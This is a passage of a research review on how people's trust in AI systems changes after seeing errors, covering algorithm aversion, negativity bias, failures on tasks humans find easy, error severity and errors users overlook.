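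After the researchers controlled for the size of the surprise, a correct answer was still less likely than an error to change a person's report (odds ratio 0.88). If 33% of reports changed after an error, about 30% would change after an equally surprising correct answer. The difference is small, but with 7,200 trials it is unlikely to be due to chance. The odds ratio doesn't measure how much the reports changed.

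Biswas and colleagues leave three explanations open. People may be more sensitive to an AI's failures, a true negativity bias. People with high beliefs may have had little room to move up. Or they may have rounded their reports, which would hide a small rise. Among people who think well of the AI, both rounding and the ceiling would hide the effect of successes more than that of failures. So the best evidence for an excess asymmetry is a gap of about three percentage points in how often people moved a slider, and nobody has ruled out rounding or the ceiling as the cause.

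The researchers also fitted models to each person's ten reports on a task. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad news fitted best in 171 of 656 cases, and a model with a single rate fitted best in only 28. The two-rate model also covers people who react more strongly to successes, so its better fit doesn't show that failures move trust more. Ten reports are too few to tell reliably which model describes a person. When the researchers generated artificial reports from the two-rate model and ran the same comparison, they identified it correctly only 40% of the time.

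*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) balanced successes and failures by making an AI right half the time on average. Its 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw which colour the AI thought was more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. They then learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. Most participants learned this relationship over 50 trials.

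The researchers explained these judgements with a model in which baseline trust, meaning trust apart from the AI's stated confidence, changes after each answer:

new baseline trust = old baseline trust + learning rate × surprise

Surprise is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the probability the person gave to the AI being right. Because the model already accounts for surprise, a negativity bias should appear as a higher learning rate after errors. The learning rate was higher after errors (0.46) than after correct answers (0.29) when the AI was overconfident, but lower after errors (0.14) than after correct answers (0.51) when it was underconfident. The two rates were closer when the AI's confidence was neither too high nor too low.

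A fixed tendency to punish errors can't produce that reversal. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from whichever outcome best reveals how the AI's confidence is off. That is plausible, but the structure of their model may explain part of the result. Besides baseline trust, the model includes the weight people give to the AI's confidence, and an answer with a stated confidence of 50% cannot change that weight. The overconfident AI's errors came with an average confidence of around 50%, so almost everything people learned from them had to appear as a change in baseline trust. The same was true of the underconfident AI's correct answers. The learning rates for the weight showed the opposite pattern, at 0.55 after the overconfident AI's correct answers and 0.05 after its errors, so people did not simply learn more from that AI's errors.

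By the model's estimate, participants also initially expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence. They only judged each answer right or wrong, so the researchers had to infer their trust entirely from those judgments.

### Isolating the excess

A cleaner experiment would begin with people who think an assistant is as likely to be wrong as right. Their belief could then move up to 50 points in either direction, and a success and a failure would be equally surprising, so each should move it equally far. The experimenter would randomly assign people to see a success or a failure, use questions of the same difficulty, and make the success worth as much money as the failure costs. If belief still fell more on average after a failure than it rose after a success, the difference would be excess asymmetry.

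If someone thinks an AI has a 50% chance of being right, a correct answer and an error surprise them equally, so we can compare their effects on trust directly. At other starting beliefs, the comparison requires matching for surprise, which is less convincing. A correct answer surprises someone who starts at 40% as much as an error surprises someone who starts at 60%, but these are different people, or the same person at different times, and they may differ in other ways that matter.

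The experimenter would still need to know the prior strength to identify the bias. Suppose people's trust rises by three points after a success and falls by six after a failure. If their prior strength is nine, they should move five points either way, so they react too little to success and slightly too much to failure. If it is four, they should move ten points, so they react too little to both, and it would be wrong to tell them that they overreact to errors. The experimenter could make prior strength easier to estimate by first showing everyone the same long record, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

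This experiment would need many people because the first outcome moves each person away from 50%, so each provides only one clean observation. If individual changes have a standard deviation of ten points, it would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between the average rise and the average fall. Testing each person with several unfamiliar assistants would require fewer people, but their experience with one assistant could affect what they expect from the next.

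A bias among people who start out thinking an AI is right 50% of the time might also not appear with the assistants people actually use, which they presumably think are right more often. To look for it among people who start at 80% or 90%, researchers would have to compare each rise and fall in trust with the size it should have been, and a poor estimate of how firmly people held their initial belief would distort the results.

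## Errors by machines and the same errors by people

A driver who picks a slow route to work will probably not dwell on it, but may stop using a satnav that makes the same mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses a similar example to suggest that people tolerate errors from humans that they would not tolerate from machines. Algorithm aversion means choosing a human forecaster over a better algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

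Discussions of algorithm aversion often conflate three claims: that people prefer humans before seeing any forecasts, that they abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, and that they abandon it faster than they would abandon a person who made the same error. Only the third is a double standard, in which people update their beliefs differently depending on who made the error. The first is a matter of starting beliefs or taste, and the second may only reflect people learning that the algorithm is worse than they thought.

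Some researchers define algorithm aversion differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, counted any failure to follow an algorithm's correct advice as aversion. The rate was 44.4% among the cadets and 45.1% among the public. The paper acknowledges that some of these people may have had nothing against the algorithm and just felt sure of their first answer.

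### Betting on a model or a person

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with about 2,400 participants. In three, people read the applications of past business students and predicted how well each had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, people predicted where each US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task.

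In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's forecasts alongside the true results, to see a human's (usually their own), to see both, or to see neither. Participants then chose whether the model or the human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The paper shows these choices only as a chart, but *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data from the largest study, gives the counts:

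| Forecasts seen before choosing | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

A small majority of participants who had seen no forecasts bet on the model rather than on themselves, so these figures do not support the claim that people prefer humans from the start.

They do support the claim that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it perform. Of the participants who had not seen the model's forecasts, 57% chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. The choice was expensive, since the model would have earned people an average of 49 cents and their own forecasts 30 cents. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen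 it at work, although in one study that difference could have been chance. (Dietvorst and colleagues ran the largest study as a repeat of a smaller one because some similar studies had given weaker results.)

The evidence for a double standard is weaker. Dietvorst and colleagues write that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing them make "the same mistake", but the mistakes were not matched. The humans' errors were larger, and participants saw a series of forecasts rather than one error. The researchers inferred the double standard because seeing the model's forecasts significantly reduced the share of people who chose the model, while seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human. A significant result and a non-significant one do not show that the two effects differ.

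Seeing only the model's forecasts cut the share of people choosing the model by 10 percentage points, and seeing only their own cut the share choosing themselves by 6. With about 260 people in each group, this 4-point gap could easily be chance. Seeing both sets of forecasts cut the share choosing the model from 54% to 42%, a difference too large to put down to chance. The model made about half as much error as the people did, so seeing both should have increased its share if errors had counted equally against whoever made them.

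### Expecting machines to be nearly perfect

People might lose trust in an algorithm after an error because they expected too much of it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) as finding that people often believe algorithms perform almost perfectly, and Renier and colleagues (2021) as finding that people lose trust in algorithms faster than in humans after errors. If the first finding explains the second, people could be judging algorithms and humans by the same standard but reacting more strongly to an algorithm's errors because they expected fewer of them.

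Dietvorst and colleagues measured these expectations in the airline task. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6.0. They expected to get 16.7 right themselves, but people got 2.2. They overestimated both the model and themselves, and the overestimate was proportionally larger for themselves.

People seem to have learned about the model's forecasting and their own at nearly the same rate. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts gave an estimate of 15.2 states for the model, about 15 lower than the newcomers' estimate. For people who had seen only their own forecasts, the estimate for themselves was 8.4, about 8 lower than the newcomers'. The newcomers' estimate for the model was further from the truth, so the larger drop need not reflect a double standard. The drop closed 62% of the gap for the model and 57% for people's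 estimate of themselves.

In the student task, by contrast, people learned faster about the model than about humans. Participants who had not seen the model's forecasts thought it would come within five percentiles of a student's true result 47% of the time. Those who had seen them said 28%, and the true rate, judging by the bonuses, was about 18%. Their estimate had closed 64% of the gap to the true rate, compared with 42% when participants judged themselves. In the study where the human was another participant, estimates closed 44% of the gap for the model and 27% for the human. With about 90 people in each group, neither study can rule out chance. Participants may also have held firmer beliefs about people than about an unfamiliar formula, which would justify changing their beliefs about people less.

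High expectations can't fully explain people's choices, because those choices did not always follow their beliefs about accuracy. Participants thought the model was more likely than a human to be exactly right, contrary to some writers' suggestion that people pick a human because they think an algorithm is less likely to make a perfect forecast. Yet among people in the largest study who considered the model more likely to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly after seeing the model perform. Seeing it perform seems to have put people off the model more than their stated beliefs would predict.

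### Believing that only people learn

A person may learn from a mistake, so it is weaker evidence about their next forecast than the same mistake by a fixed formula, which will repeat it. Anyone who believes this can rationally react more strongly to the formula's error.

Participants in four of the studies did hold this belief. On a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better), they gave average ratings of 3.7 to 3.9 for learning from mistakes and 3.6 to 3.9 for getting better with practice. They were right about the model, which never changed, but probably too optimistic about people. In the one study where everybody practised with feedback, their forecasts missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 afterwards.

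Participants gave these ratings after choosing a forecaster, so some may have been justifying their choice, and the ratings don't show that the belief caused anyone to abandon the model. A proper test would randomly assign people to see either an algorithm that improves with experience or one that doesn't, with the same number of errors in both records, and compare how many in each group keep using it. The result would matter for current AI systems because developers keep updating them.

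### Preferences before any error

Studies conflict on whether people prefer humans to algorithms from the start. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) lists studies in which people wanted a human to weigh the information, or gave more weight to an expert's forecast than to an algorithm's. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the opposite and called it algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people making visual estimates or forecasting the popularity of songs followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who made forecasts regularly.

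Collins suggests in *Algorithm aversion* that these findings can be reconciled if part of what looks like distrust of algorithms is reluctance to take advice from anyone. That would help explain why participants in the Dietvorst experiments were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. It can't be the whole explanation, because participants who had seen the model perform were less willing to bet on it even when the alternative was a stranger.

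Two large reviews from 2025 suggest that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. People favoured AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not need a personal approach. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI only about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that the resistance is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

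Neither average is good evidence of how trust changes after an error. A person who starts out preferring AI can still judge its errors more harshly than a human's, and someone who dislikes AI may react the same way to both.

### Errors by a generative tool

Much of the older research used statistical forecasts, which people may judge differently from a chatbot or an image generator. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 US adults ten of the tool's attempts, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents whenever it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

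People relied less on the tool after seeing more errors, but they did not abandon it. Someone who took the record at face value and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. Participants' bids fell by only about 6 cents. A Bayesian with a prior worth about 25 observations would have reacted about as weakly. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted their ability to do it well. The experiment can't reveal a double standard, because no participant saw a human make the same errors.

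### When an AI catches an expert's mistake

Two experiments from 2026 measured trust in both a human and an AI, but only the human made mistakes. In the first, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with an adviser. For about half of them, the adviser failed to notice that one of the chosen courses was invalid. Depending on the group, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, found it by asking an AI to check, or heard about it from an AI monitoring the session. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

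Participants still trusted the adviser less after a mistake. In the groups without an AI, they rated an adviser who had made a mistake at 64 out of 100 and one who had not at 85. When the adviser asked the AI to check, the ratings were 67 and 83. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly according to whether the adviser had made a mistake.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then repeated the design in a medical setting. They asked 166 people to imagine themselves as patients while a technician scanned a leg for blood clots. The technician made either two mistakes or none, and always corrected them. Combining the two experiments, average trust in the expert was 68 out of 100 after mistakes and 79 without them. Among the 219 people whose expert had an AI, all three ratings of trust in the expert were lower after mistakes, while none of the three ratings of trust in the AI changed detectably.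 (Each person took part once, so these are differences between groups rather than updates by any one person.)

The AI never made an error in these experiments, so they can't show how the same people would have judged one, and the results don't establish a double standard in favour of machines. In the medical experiment, the AI caught the technician's mistakes in one group and correctly confirmed that there were none in the other, so a learner who only counted its right answers would have trusted it equally in both. The experiments therefore concern who gets the blame when a person makes an error and a machine corrects it. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants held the expert responsible, but they inferred this from the trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility.

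The results show that people aren't always lenient towards humans. People lost trust in these experts over mistakes that did no lasting harm, while people in the Dietvorst experiments mostly kept their confidence in amateur forecasters who made large errors. Expectations may again be part of the reason. Students expect an adviser to know which courses are valid, but few people would expect a stranger to predict how somebody's career will turn out.

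Kim and colleagues analysed ratings of the expert and the AI separately, and they do not claim that trust in the expert changed significantly more than trust in the AI. As in the Dietvorst experiments, one significant and one non-significant result don't establish a difference. That would have required a single analysis testing whether the effect of a mistake on trust differed between the expert and the AI. Such a test might well have found a difference. In the medical experiment, when the technician had made mistakes, people rated the AI as slightly more trustworthy and the technician as less trustworthy.

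## Mistakes on tasks that people find easy

Few people would expect a course adviser to overlook an invalid course, but AI systems are notorious for failing at things that people find easy. ChatGPT has passed an MBA course in operations management, yet it miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". The case for trusting an AI much less after such a mistake runs as follows:

1. Within a field such as mathematics, ability is a single quantity, so anyone who is better at some problems is at least as good at all the others.
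2. Failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability.
3. What is easy for people is easy for AI.
4. So when an AI fails at something people find easy, it probably has low ability, and users should trust it much less.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson made an early form of this claim in 2006, concluding that an automated aid's failures on tasks people find easy undermine trust in it. In their experiment, people searched for targets with an aid that missed some targets, either on easy trials or on difficult ones.

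### What an easy mistake reveals about a person

Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils fail 2% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while weak pupils fail 20% and 90%. The teacher then watches the pupil attempt one problem.

| What the teacher sees | Chance the pupil is strong | Chance the pupil is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 9% | 91% |
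| Fails a hard problem | 36% | 64% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% | 45% |
| Solves a hard problem | 83% | 17% |

Weak pupils fail easy problems ten times as often as strong pupils do, but they fail hard problems less than twice as often. Failing an easy problem is therefore much stronger evidence of weakness than failing a hard one. Success is more informative on hard problems, because most pupils, weak or strong, can solve easy ones.

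A mistake on an easy problem is good evidence that a pupil is weak only if strong pupils rarely make such mistakes. If most of these mistakes were slips that strong pupils made almost as often as weak ones, they would reveal little about ability.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of judging people the ability model, and they studied whether people also apply it to AI. Doing so involves human projection, which means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI. Their formula allows for degrees of it:

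perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

λ ranges from 0, for someone who knows exactly which tasks are hard for the AI, to 1, for someone who judges a task's difficulty for the AI purely by its difficulty for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people start from a task's difficulty for humans and adjust using whatever they know about the AI, so those who know least should project most. That could be a sensible way to cope with ignorance, and the researchers take no position on whether projection is an error.

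(They print their formal condition on failures with the inequality reversed, which would make a hard failure the worse sign. Their predictions follow the pattern in the table.)

### When an AI fails easy and hard problems alike

The argument doesn't hold if an AI's failures are unrelated to what people find hard. Suppose a good AI fails 10% of problems and a poor one fails 30%, however hard people find them. Someone who initially thinks an AI is equally likely to be good or poor should put the chance that it is poor at 75% after seeing it fail once, whatever the problem. Failing a sum that a child could do is then no stronger evidence of a poor AI than failing one that would stump a teacher, so users are right to count every error equally.

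In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested GPT-3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. GPT-3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. On the easiest tenth, which people got right about 95% of the time, people did better than GPT-3.5.

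Even so, an easy failure can be a worse sign than a hard one. A user who wonders how good an AI is needs to know how often good and poor AIs each make that mistake, and the failure rates of a single model can't answer that. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the problems to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The straight lines they fitted imply these failure rates:

| Model | Problems that nobody gets wrong | Problems that 90% of people get wrong |
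|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 24% |
| Bard | 26% | 53% |

If someone thinks they are equally likely to be using GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, a failure on one of the easiest problems should raise their estimate of the chance that it is GPT-3.5 to 88%, while a failure on one of the hardest should raise it only to 69%. Failing an easy problem is stronger evidence because GPT-4 almost never failed the easiest ones.

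These figures are rough because they rest on rounded slopes and only about 20 errors by GPT-4. But they suggest that users can reasonably react more strongly to a mistake on an easy problem, even when a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to whether a given AI will fail it.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

To test whether people expect tasks that are harder for humans to be harder for AI too, Dreyfuss and Raux asked 222 people to judge a randomly chosen human test-taker and 911 to judge ChatGPT. Neither group knew about the other. Participants tried ten of the maths problems and estimated the chance that the person or the AI had answered each one correctly. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus.

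Participants expected a higher success rate from ChatGPT (80% on average) than from a human (64%), but they expected both to do worse on problems that people find harder. For every ten-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, the average estimate fell by 6.6 points for the human and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, while GPT-3.5's actual success rate fell by only about one point. Participants therefore overestimated GPT-3.5 on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Bard's success rate fell by about three points, close to the decline participants expected of ChatGPT.

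The experiment then tested the effect of a single mistake. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved one very hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and estimated again. This second problem was either one of the easiest or one of the hardest, and ChatGPT had either solved it or failed. Other participants made the same estimates about a human.

Based on the reported slope, an easy failure lowered belief in ChatGPT by about 5 points more than a hard failure did. For a human, the difference was about 11 points. People therefore held easy mistakes against the AI, though perhaps less than against a person, since the gap between 5 and 11 could be due to chance. How hard people find a problem mattered more after successes. Belief rose by about 13 points more when ChatGPT solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

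### Overusing an AI that solves hard problems

Projection can also make people trust an AI too much. Someone who sees an AI beat people at hard problems, and who thinks of ability as a single quantity, will conclude that it must beat them at easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, when there are two kinds of problem, a person who projects fully ends up using an AI for both or for neither. Those who give it up stop seeing its answers, so they get no new evidence that could change their minds.

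In the experiment that tested this, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to delegate a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems were at grade-school level, where people succeeded 78% of the time, and half were at high-school level, where people succeeded 23% of the time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. Participants then decided who would answer ten more problems of each kind. The best strategy was to choose people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

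For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and produced its answers as if typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group made the best choice (55% against 73%).

The people who overused the AI had the chance to see it fail a third of the grade-school problems, yet they still chose it for those problems. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that mistakes on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust. Overusing the AI also made little difference to the expected score, since using it for everything would solve 13.2 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

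The experiment provides only indirect evidence of projection, because Dreyfuss and Raux varied how the AI looked and assumed that a human-like appearance would increase projection. The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, although the difference in overuse remained after the researchers controlled for starting beliefs. In an earlier run with 309 people, without school-level labels on the problems, overuse was also lower with the black box, but the researchers did not find that more people made the best choice.

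### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to answers that people have already checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong subject. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misunderstood the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless, and a person would be much less likely to make that mistake.

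The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of failures like these. They kept five pairs in which parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but thought a reasonable person much less likely to make one of the mistakes. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw the more reasonable failures and the rest saw the stranger ones.

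Trust fell 75% further after the stranger answers, and estimates of how often the chatbot was right fell 80% further. Participants could then choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the stranger answers, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it, or only about 6 and 15 people.

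Because the answers were equally useless, the difference in trust can't be a reaction to how much help people received. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange failure isn't a sign of low quality in an AI as it would be in a person, and they point out that parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. But the parents didn't know beforehand how good Dewey was. If bad chatbots give strange answers more often than good ones, the parents were right to trust it less. The experiment can't test this because it didn't compare chatbots.

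### Bids after easy and hard errors

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, in which people bid to use an AI tool, also tested the effect of mistakes on easy tasks. The researchers placed the tool's errors on either the simplest of the ten diagrams or the most complex ones. Before collecting data, they registered the prediction that errors on simple diagrams would lower bids more. They had some reason to expect this from an earlier study they cite, by Papenmeier and colleagues (2022), in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate when its errors fell on tasks labelled easy rather than difficult or impossible.

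Participants bid an average of 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the experiment. These ratings changed significantly less favourably after easy-task errors, but the test was one-sided, meaning it looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have fallen just short of significance. The statements were also about AI in general, so the ratings don't measure how accurate people thought this tool was.

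These results may not conflict with those of Dreyfuss and Raux. In the maths experiment, a mistake on an easy problem lowered belief by about five percentage points more than a mistake on a hard one. With a 50-cent prize, five percentage points would be worth 2.5 cents, close to the difference Anthis and colleagues found. They chose their sample size to detect a difference of about five cents, so they could easily have missed a difference half that size.

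If the two experiments disagree, it may be because people were judging different things. Everyone in the maths experiment estimated the AI's chances on a single very hard problem, while people in the diagram experiment bid on eight diagrams that ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had watched the tool fail on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for those and more for the complex ones. The published averages combine all eight diagrams, so they could stay about the same even if people changed their bids in this way.

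Anthis and colleagues suggest that an odd pattern of errors does little harm when people can see the pattern clearly. Calculators, for example, are nothing like people, but users know what they can do. The diagrams in the experiment appeared in roughly increasing or decreasing order of complexity, so the errors clustered at one end and participants could learn when to avoid the tool. In the maths experiment, participants saw only one result, so they had no pattern to learn. This explanation is plausible, but a third of the Morgan group still overused the AI after 60 chances to learn a simple pattern. Anthis and colleagues propose testing the idea with errors that are harder to predict, such as ones that depend on unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

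Participants in the diagram experiment also saw a summary of the tool's results before they bid, including the percentage of errors. Seeing a percentage probably makes people focus more on how many errors the tool made than on which diagrams it got wrong. Neither experiment compared people who saw a summary with people who didn't, so the summary's effect is unknown.

More direct evidence supports experience with AI as an explanation. Dreyfuss and Raux tracked people's beliefs about ChatGPT in late 2023, and only 24% of those people had ever used AI. In the diagram experiment, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task ones, while those who followed AI more closely did not. This fits the idea that people judge how difficult a task is for AI by how difficult it is for humans when they have little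 other information. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and it was one of dozens of comparisons, although they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also grouped people by how often they read about AI, not how often they used it.

### How often current models fail easy tasks

Models much better than GPT-3.5 still make mistakes on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average score was 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

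Requiring consistency lowers any score. A model that is right 97% of the time would answer four questions in a row correctly only about 89% of the time, even if its errors were independent. People who use a very good model every day should expect to see it get an easy question wrong eventually. These scores don't show how soon, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

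The exam also separated good models from poor ones, with consistency scores ranging from 19% to 92% among 12 representative models. So a user who doesn't know how good their model is can learn a lot from seeing it fail an easy question. But what they learn may apply only to some tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a model that miscounts coffee mugs may still be reliable with text.

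## Severity, false alarms, misses and repeated errors

Suppose an assistant that reads recipes and warns about nuts fails to mention the walnuts in a cake. The guest might merely dislike walnuts, or might have an allergy that could kill them. The walnuts might be whole and on top of the cake, where the cook can't overlook them, or ground into flour and mixed into the batter. The assistant might instead have warned about nuts in a cake that had none. A guest who merely dislikes walnuts would lose no more than a slice of cake from either error. The assistant might also have made a mistake last week, either missing walnuts or getting an oven temperature wrong.

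Errors differ in how severe they are, how noticeable they are, whether they are misses or false alarms, and whether they repeat an earlier error. Each property can be changed while the others stay roughly the same, but experiments often change several at once. For example, if a driverless train's detection system misses a person on the track, someone may die, but if it mistakes a bin for a person, the train only brakes and runs late. A study that compares these two errors is comparing different levels of severity as well as a miss with a false alarm.

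### How much harm the error did

The missed walnuts are the same evidence about the assistant's accuracy whether or not a guest is allergic, so the allergy should change only how much risk the cook will accept. The cook can reasonably stop using the assistant for the allergic guest and keep using it for everyone else.

Some chatbot users describe this kind of adjustment. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how hallucinations, meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact, had affected their trust. Of those asked, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant one. About a tenth said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One said they would never trust ChatGPT with important, complex questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about. That person may simply have more to lose from a mistake and less chance of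 spotting it, even if they don't think ChatGPT is less accurate on important questions.

In *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026) tried to vary harm separately from error in travel advice. They showed 241 students in Spain a ChatGPT plan for three days in Barcelona, with or without mistakes such as a restaurant that doesn't exist. The students then read how following the advice had turned out. On a seven-point scale, their intention to follow the plan averaged 4.9 after a good outcome and 3.3 after a bad one.

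That gap probably exaggerates the effect of harm. Among the students whose plan contained mistakes, 123 read about a bad outcome and only 47 about a good one, so the good-outcome group probably had a larger share of students who had seen no mistakes. The researchers also tested whether mistakes had a larger effect when the outcome was bad. They describe the result as significant, but its p-value was 0.183, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Because they compared students' intentions, the gap between the outcome groups could reflect a lower opinion of ChatGPT's accuracy, less willingness to risk a wasted trip, or both.

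In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, bad advice that did no harm reduced trust about three-quarters as much as bad advice that led users astray. Users seem to lose a set amount of trust after any error they notice, plus a smaller amount if it harms them, rather than losing trust in proportion to harm. But the experiment compared only two levels of harm, too few to show how the loss of trust changes as harm increases, and users chose whether to follow the advice. A better test would randomly assign people to lose ten cents, a dollar or ten dollars from the same error, then ask them to estimate the AI's accuracy and place a bet.

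In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the stakes fixed and varied the kind of failure. Their 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, they bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the bet and the confidence rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). Some participants saw the robot fail in one of five ways, with about 30 people in each group.

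| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.4 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.5 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.7 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.2 |

If scores had followed potential harm, their order would have been quite different, because pushing a bottle does no damage, whereas throwing away a thermos could deprive its owner of it. The actual order makes sense for a bet on whether the robot will succeed next time, which measures belief in its accuracy more than trust. Violette and colleagues suggest that people gave the robot partial credit for showing that it could pick something up and drop it in the bin. One participant said of the stapler, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." However, the results are imprecise, and the overall difference between the five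 failures was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for running three tests.

### Errors that users overlook

One reason trust did not fall after the robot threw away the thermos may be that many viewers missed the mistake. When asked whether the robot had put the bottle in the bin, 42% of those who saw it throw away the thermos said yes, although the bottle was still on the table. Viewers who had bet on the robot then saw their payment drop by $2, so some of them must have realised something had gone wrong.

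Errors in an AI's reasoning can be even easier to miss. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture with a short description, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. They left the reasoning intact, removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

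| Reasoning | People who said it had an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

Among people whose AI had made an error, trust averaged 2.0 if they noticed it and 3.1 if they didn't, which is close to the 3.2 for intact reasoning. If trust depended only on whether people noticed the error, it would have averaged 2.7 after a missing step, 2.4 after an invented detail and 2.3 after a contradiction. By this rough estimate, noticing accounts for between half and two-thirds of the differences in trust that Park and colleagues found between error types. The rest could come from the kind of error.

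Distrust may partly explain why people notice errors, though, because people who dislike a verdict have a reason to look for flaws in the argument. About one person in six reported an error in reasoning that had none. Asking people whether there is an error also prompts them to look for one, so people probably overlook missing steps even more often in ordinary use. When the researchers analysed unaltered explanations from six models, missing steps were the most common flaw.

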